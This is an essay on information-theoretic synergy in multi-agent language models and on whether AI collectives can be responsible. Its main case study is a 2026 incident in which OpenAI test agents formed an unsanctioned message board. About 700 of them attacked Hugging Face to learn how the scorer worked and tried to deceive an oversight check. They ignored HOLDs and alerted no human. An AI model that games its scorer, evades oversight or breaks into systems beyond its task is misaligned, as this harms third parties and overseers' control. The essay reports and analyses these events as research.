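Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at the bottom and another at the top, and is on whenever the switches are in different positions. If all four combinations of switch positions are equally likely, someone who sees only one switch learns nothing about the lamp, while someone who sees both knows whether it is on. In information theory, the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question is one bit, so the switches provide one bit about the lamp together and none alone. Information that parts provide only jointly is called synergy. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) gives depth perception as a natural example, because neither eye alone captures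 the three-dimensional structure that the two reveal together.

Parts can also provide redundant information, as two thermometers on the same wall do, or unique information, as when one witness saw a car's colour and another its number plate. For two parts:

total information = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergy

For the lamp, this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used this idea to test whether a group of AI agents is more than a collection of individuals. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. They cannot talk, do not know how many others there are, and learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If they all react in the same way, they may never succeed. Suppose the target is 500 and the sum is 620. If each agent lowers its number by 20, the sum falls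 to 420, and if each then raises its number by 20, it is 620 again. To hit the target, some agents have to change their numbers more than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups of agents based on GPT-4.1 in each of three conditions. One set of groups received only the rules. In another, each agent also had a persona, with an occupation, a personality and values. In the last, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do. He then asked whether pairs of agents jointly predicted their next guesses in a way that neither did alone. He also compared how well the group's present error predicted its next error with how well the individual guesses did:

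score = information from the group's present error − sum of the information from each agent's present guess

A positive score indicates synergy, but a group with synergy can still score below zero if its members provide much of the same information, because the sum counts that information more than once.

Riedl found synergy in all three conditions. Only about 3.5 per cent of groups individually passed the usual significance threshold on the second test, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance. His evidence therefore comes from pooling the groups, which gave highly significant results, and from several further checks. The instruction to think about others made the clearest difference. The joint behaviour of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only in groups given that instruction, and their members also differed most consistently in how they guessed. Yet these groups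 did not succeed significantly more often than the others. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better, which fits a task that requires agents to pursue the same target in different ways. Three other large models gave broadly similar results, while a small one mostly kept overshooting.

Synergy does not make these groups agents. The staircase switches have as much synergy as two switches can have, but they have no goals. Riedl warns that synergy does not imply sophisticated thought or consciousness, and notes that similar structures arise when something merely spreads by contagion. The groups that received only the rules also had synergy, even though their guesses were poorly coordinated.

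The amount of synergy also depends on how one describes the system. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that researchers must choose the parts, what they are supposed to predict and over what period. If we treat both staircase switches as a single part, there is no synergy, but the light works as before. Whether a collective can stop its members should not depend on such a choice.

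In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) propose a further condition for agency, that the way a system transforms its inputs must change as a result of its own past activity. The lamp fails this condition, since its wiring always treats the switches the same way. A collective that revises how it chooses letters after a complaint might satisfy it. But they do not regard this condition as sufficient either, and a collective could adapt in this way merely by finding more profitable threats.

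### Copies that act alike

Suppose two copies of one model read the same hundred case files and decide in each case whether to send a letter. Both say yes to the same fifty and no to the other fifty. Knowing one copy's answer is then enough to know the other's, so each answer provides a full bit of information about the other, although the copies have never communicated. They agree because they read the same files and have the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output.

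The copies are similar but not integrated, and statistics about their behaviour can easily conceal the difference. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) warns that a measure of shared information cannot by itself distinguish direct interaction from common input, or from the effects of a model's architecture and instructions. Riedl and Rosas add that people use "integration" both for parts that carry the same information and for parts that contribute different information to a joint result. Perfect clones acting in step can be integrated only in the first sense. A person who recognises a face and remembers a promise needs the second, because the two abilities contribute different information.

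An experiment can distinguish copies that share information from copies that are merely similar. If someone tells only the copy in the first city that a debtor has died, and the copy in the second city stops writing to him, information has passed between them. If the second copy carries on, they were merely similar. Showing both copies a court order and watching both stop would not prove that the collective had stopped its parts, since each may have obeyed separately. If a developer stopped both by retraining the model, the developer would have controlled them, not the collective.

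Similarity also matters less to blame than it might seem. If one copy threatens the pensioner, that is good evidence that another copy would have done the same with the same file, but the other copy still did not threaten him, just as a man does not commit his identical twin's burglary. And shared weights don't guarantee similar behaviour. Riedl's agents all ran on one model, but giving them different personas was enough to make them behave differently.

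### Is the coordinator the agent?

Suppose the debt firm puts a coordinator in charge of its five agents. The coordinator receives each case, assigns the work, reads the reports and is the only one that can release a letter. Control of the system is now largely unified. But the coordinator may just be an agent that uses the other five as tools, in which case the pensioner's complaint would be against the coordinator, not the collective.

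Philosophers have had a similar dispute over corporations. As Fourie recounts, Peter French argued that a corporation's organisational chart and decision-making rules turn individuals' intentions and acts into a corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always originate in the members. His reply is more persuasive when one member does all the deciding. Kim and colleagues count a system as a single agent if all its reasoning takes place in one loop, however many tools it uses. A helper that exists for one request, returns a paragraph and disappears is itself a reasoning loop, but it does much the same job as a web search.

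Shekkizhar and colleagues provide some evidence that the lead agent matters most. Replacing it changed the scores considerably, whereas replacing its specialists raised scores about as often as it lowered them. But the scores mostly assessed a document that the lead agent had written, and longer documents tended to score higher. The changes may therefore reflect how the lead agent writes rather than how it controls the team.

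A better experiment would replace the coordinator and keep the rules, the records and the other agents. Suppose that under the old coordinator the system had promised not to write to the pensioner again. If the new coordinator keeps the promise because the records and procedures require it, the commitment belongs to the organisation, but if the letters resume because the new coordinator is less scrupulous, the restraint came from the old coordinator.

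The experimenter could also order the coordinator to break the firm's policy and see whether anything in the collective prevents it. A reviewing agent that can only object is like the security agent whose BLOCK message had no effect. If the mail program sends letters only with the reviewer's approval, the coordinator is more like a prime minister whom a court can overrule, and there is more reason to attribute the decision to the collective as a whole.

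List's example of the replaced cerebellum does not settle the question, because nobody has yet shown that the whole system is an agent in this case. If the coordinator is the only agent, any judgment the system has is that one member's, so the case does not support the ambitious version of the compositional argument. Builders can avoid this by leaving no member in charge, but in a collective that relies on shared memory alone, they also remove the member best placed to stop the others.

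## The 2026 message board of about 1,200 AI agents

Several of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted as coordinators, though nobody had appointed them. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of how well they could exploit software flaws, and meant each to work alone. But about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack.

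*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents organised themselves. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

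Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete by permitted means, so they looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. Hundreds of agents worked for days to deceive this check, although OpenAI was not running one.

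### How the agents organised themselves

The board began on the evening of 8 July with a request for help from an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. They used names to address one another and a small vocabulary to manage things that several of them wanted to use. An "owner" was in charge of a shared file or project. Agents used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to oppose a proposed action, and STOP to call for an action to end.

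These conventions sometimes worked well. In one team, agent B owned a file that disappeared while B was not answering messages. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to write there. D found a precedent in which another agent had waited and then stepped in, so it announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so D restored the file, and B thanked it on returning.

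At other times they were close to useless. One agent gave others about forty seconds to veto a riskier plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. Other agents ignored HOLDs. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. Nineteen agents had published keys for this by the end of the day, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

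About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent this successor a file of its findings. The successor then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on part of the work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with the successor. But it never controlled the board, sending roughly 20 per cent of all assignments on 9 July and about 5 per cent on 11 July, when other agents were directing the attack. The investigators identified eleven main coordinators of the attack, and the successor was not a leading one.

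### "We should obey collective"

Some of the board's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The successor appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run one of these experiments and wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." It then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A had nothing to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A noted that it was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, weighed this against fairness and the value of the result to others, and decided to go ahead. The investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

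The volunteers sacrificed less than it may seem. KAM1196A had already seen the answer to its task in a way that it thought would disqualify it, so it expected to fail whatever it did. Another volunteer, which had a very large budget left, reasoned that its prospects might already be close to zero. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment withdrew from its own version minutes before the end, because it judged the benefit too small to justify the risk.

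The word "we" is also misleading, because a single agent in these transcripts often calls itself "we". The famous sentence therefore means roughly "I should obey the collective". The agent writes like someone who regards the group as a separate authority, whereas a neuron has no such view of the brain.

An agent's written reasoning also doesn't reliably show what caused it to act. A model may write down a respectable reason for something it would have done anyway, and models learned words such as "team", "promise" and "sacrifice" from human writing. To show that the appeal to the collective mattered, an experimenter would have to rerun KAM1196A without that appeal and see whether it still volunteered.

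The public also has only an indirect and incomplete view of the transcripts. OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote only thirty passages of reasoning, so they paraphrased the others. Some activity was missing from their data, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsifications that the agents had made as tests. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had other agents do most of the reading. These analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. The investigators warn that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying and may have exaggerated how well coordinated those agents were. One analyst failed to say plainly that an agent's action was malicious, and another defended the action partly by arguing that the board had approved it.

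The counts of messages and participants are more reliable than any explanation of motives because they are based on many messages and transcripts rather than a few striking passages.

### Grinbaum's account of the Board

In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) uses "the Board" to mean the social order that arose among the agents, as distinct from the software that stored their messages. He thinks it shows what he calls self-transcendence, in which individuals together produce an order that then constrains them as if it came from outside. A queue, for example, exists only because people stand in it, yet whoever arrives next finds it already there and has to go to the back.

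In Grinbaum's view, the Board was more than a crowd because nobody set it up deliberately, its conventions and projects outlasted particular agents, it had different roles, such as owner, coordinator and recruiter, and agents treated what came from it as a reason for acting, as KAM1196A did. Laboratory populations of agents had already settled on shared names, but no member demanded that another keep a promise to the group.

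Yet Grinbaum does not regard the Board as a responsible person, or claim that it meets the usual conditions for a corporate agent. Its membership kept changing and had no clear boundary. It had no single procedure for making decisions, and no institution through which anyone could hold it responsible. More generally, he claims that responsibility belongs to practices of settling conflicts and passing judgment, and is not a further ability that appears once a system is complex enough.

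Grinbaum is right that exchanging seventy thousand messages does not by itself make a group of agents responsible. But few defenders of group responsibility base it on complexity alone. A system could be very complex without meeting List's conditions or reaching de Haan's threshold of moral competence, so Grinbaum's point does not refute their views.

The positive half is harder to accept, because a practice of judgment is not enough to make its target responsible. The termites that the friars took to court were no more to blame after the trial than before it. A wrongdoer can also be responsible where no working practice exists to judge him. A slave owner whose society had no court that would hear his slaves could still deserve their resentment. Practices still matter because courts and regulators need procedures for establishing who did what. Nobody could summon the Board to answer for the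 attack, which is a serious practical defect. But if the Board had been capable of moral judgment and control, the lack of a suitable court would not have excused it.

Grinbaum faces a further difficulty. The agents held one another to promises, objected to one another's plans and apologised for mistakes. If taking part in such exchanges made something responsible, the individual agents would have a better claim to responsibility than the Board.

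### Was the board one agent?

Agents on the board changed their behaviour in response to its news. When one agent volunteered for an experiment that might crash it and then fell silent, others concluded within about ten minutes that the loss was permanent and posted warnings against repeating the attempt. Agents were much more cautious afterwards. After one agent reported a breakthrough against Hugging Face on 11 July and another confirmed it, participation in the attack rose from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to more than 90 per cent. Some similarities between agents did not come from communication. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, as copies of one model might. But a third inspected a mailbox and then copied it, so information was passing between them. The board therefore passes the test of sharing information, far more clearly than MoltBook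 did, although its members also shared the false belief about the scorer and nobody corrected it.

The board does much worse at resolving conflicts among its commitments. One agent asked whether it could email a researcher to request access to a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. The name on the veto suggests that it came from the same agent whose discoveries made the attack possible. An agent with coherent commitments would have had to ask why a polite email was wrong if breaking into a company was acceptable. The investigators describe no such discussion. Teams could settle a dispute about a file, but the board had no way to keep its decisions consistent with each other.

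The board also could not reliably stop its members. The agent with the email obeyed a veto, but a HOLD or a VETO worked only when the agent concerned read it and chose to respect it. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it, which made no difference to the others. Another reasoned that it was free to explore further because nobody had posted a HOLD. The attack ended for reasons outside the board. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all eleven main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time, probably because some external process shut them down. The next day Hugging Face locked out those that remained. The board fails this test because no member or procedure had the power to call off the whole attack, although the investigators do not report that any agent tried.

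It makes sense to speak of the agents on the board as one collective with changing members, though only for a few days. The founder's findings passed to its successor, new coordinators appeared after the old ones had gone, and agents that found the board after 13 July adopted the practice of signing messages. This collective is not the same one as the agents that had used another message board in June, because OpenAI erased those messages on 6 July, and running the same model again does not carry over a commitment. The July collective no longer exists to answer for anything, since OpenAI has deactivated the research model and restricted access to it.

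### A brain, a swarm or a loose organisation?

The case for comparing the board to a brain is that its members shared information widely and divided the work. During the attack, agents took on separate "lanes" and reported their findings to the others. But the board lacked a brain's unity of control, and its members were very unlike neurons, since each had its own task and could weigh that task against the group's demands.

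A honeybee swarm is a closer match for the way agents rushed to join the attack. Each new participant made the project more visible to the rest, much as scouts recruit other scouts to a good nest site. No part of the board decided for the whole, and the messages stayed in place while agents came and went, like a scent trail. However, bees do not assign tasks to named colleagues, cite precedents or complain about broken promises. A swarm also has more unified control than the board had, since the whole swarm leaves for the chosen site together.

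The agents on the board are best described as a loose organisation, like the volunteers who turn up after a flood. Some volunteers give out jobs, and others accept because the jobs seem useful. People agree that whoever fetched the pump is in charge of it, and someone who leaves hands over a list. The group is fairly orderly, but nobody can dismiss a volunteer or commit everyone to a plan. The comparison is imperfect because the agents were nearly all copies of one model, which probably made it easier for them to understand and trust one another. They were also less spontaneous than volunteers. OpenAI says in a post about the incident that it lets models delegate work to other agents in some of its training and evaluation, so the agents may have learned at least part of this behaviour there.

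Such an organisation need not be a group agent. By List's test, there is reason to count it as one only if we cannot explain the attack without ascribing beliefs and goals to the board as a whole. Members of a group agent can disagree, so the few agents that refused or hesitated do not settle the matter. Grinbaum is right that we cannot explain what one agent did from its original task alone, because we also need the promises and assignments that others had posted. But those are messages between agents, and we can explain the attack without adding a belief or goal that belonged to the board and not to its members.

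Grinbaum collects several stronger descriptions that appeared in the press within days, including "swarm", "hierarchical quasi-government" and "hive mind". "Hive mind" suggests a single mind whose members have no independent judgment. The term fits how quickly most agents joined the attack, but members of a hive mind should not need to recruit one another, haggle over promises or check signatures to find out who is speaking. "Hierarchical" is also too strong. The investigators had an AI analyst classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Almost all wanted information about the scorer, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour.

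Grinbaum expects people to go further and look for a founding scene. In the ancient Jewish *Book of the Watchers*, two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon before they commit a wrong together, because their leader is afraid of being punished alone. The agents swore no such oath, and some of them had begun using another board in the same run about five hours before the main one.

If the board was a loose organisation, the compositional argument depends mainly on what its members were capable of. Many of them wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One explained that it was continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. None alerted a human being, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. In Fischer's terms, these agents recognised moral considerations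 much better than they reacted to them, if they recognised them at all.

The most interesting exception is the agent that refused to join the attack. In a comment on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader asked for its name so that people could honour it. Such praise makes sense only if the agent could judge for itself that the attack was wrong, and its one recorded line of reasoning is weak evidence that it could. If the reader is right, the board had members capable of moral judgment, as a company does. If the reader is wrong, the agents lacked that judgment and connecting them did not supply it, since the only recorded refusal on moral grounds came from a single agent. Either way, the board is not an example of a responsible collective whose members are incapable of responsibility.

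### Who remains answerable

Grinbaum worries that once "the rogue collective" becomes the villain of the story, people will pay less attention to those who designed, deployed and supervised the agents. List's work gives a way to keep them in view. He thinks human beings can share responsibility for what an AI system does if they have played one of three roles:

- an enacting role, such as knowingly and willingly operating the system;
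- an authorising role, such as that of its owner, its provider or a regulator;
- a design role, such as creating the system or setting the policies under which it runs.

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have operated the agents in order to attack Hugging Face, so nobody can be blamed under the enacting role for the attack itself. The role does apply to the decision to keep running such tests. According to its technical report, OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, during an earlier run of the same test. The staff who investigated found that agents were using an improvised message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. That advice may have been reasonable given what the team knew, but the team owes an explanation of it.

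The authorising role belongs to whoever approved the restart on 7 July, after two days of repairs. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not then know that there was a message board or realise how much the agents' communication with each other mattered. Ignorance can excuse them as individuals, but staff at the company had identified a board ten days earlier, and what they knew did not reach the people who needed it. In this respect, information spread less well within OpenAI than among the agents. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended.

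The people in the design role trained the models, built the shared environment and chose the tests. Part of the research model's training took place while agents were already using an unauthorised message board. The impossible tasks were an accident, but they gave hundreds of agents the same reason to look for a way around the rules. List does not think unpredictability alone excuses a manufacturer, so it would not be enough for the designers to reply that they could not have predicted what followed. There had also been warnings, and OpenAI accepts with hindsight that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

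OpenAI as a company is also a much better candidate for responsibility than the message board. It has procedures for making decisions, it took its own systems offline in July, and it will still exist when Hugging Face wants an explanation or compensation. Neither the company nor any person may deserve full blame for some of the harm. As with the pedestrians in List's stampede, that would not show that the message board deserves the rest of the blame.
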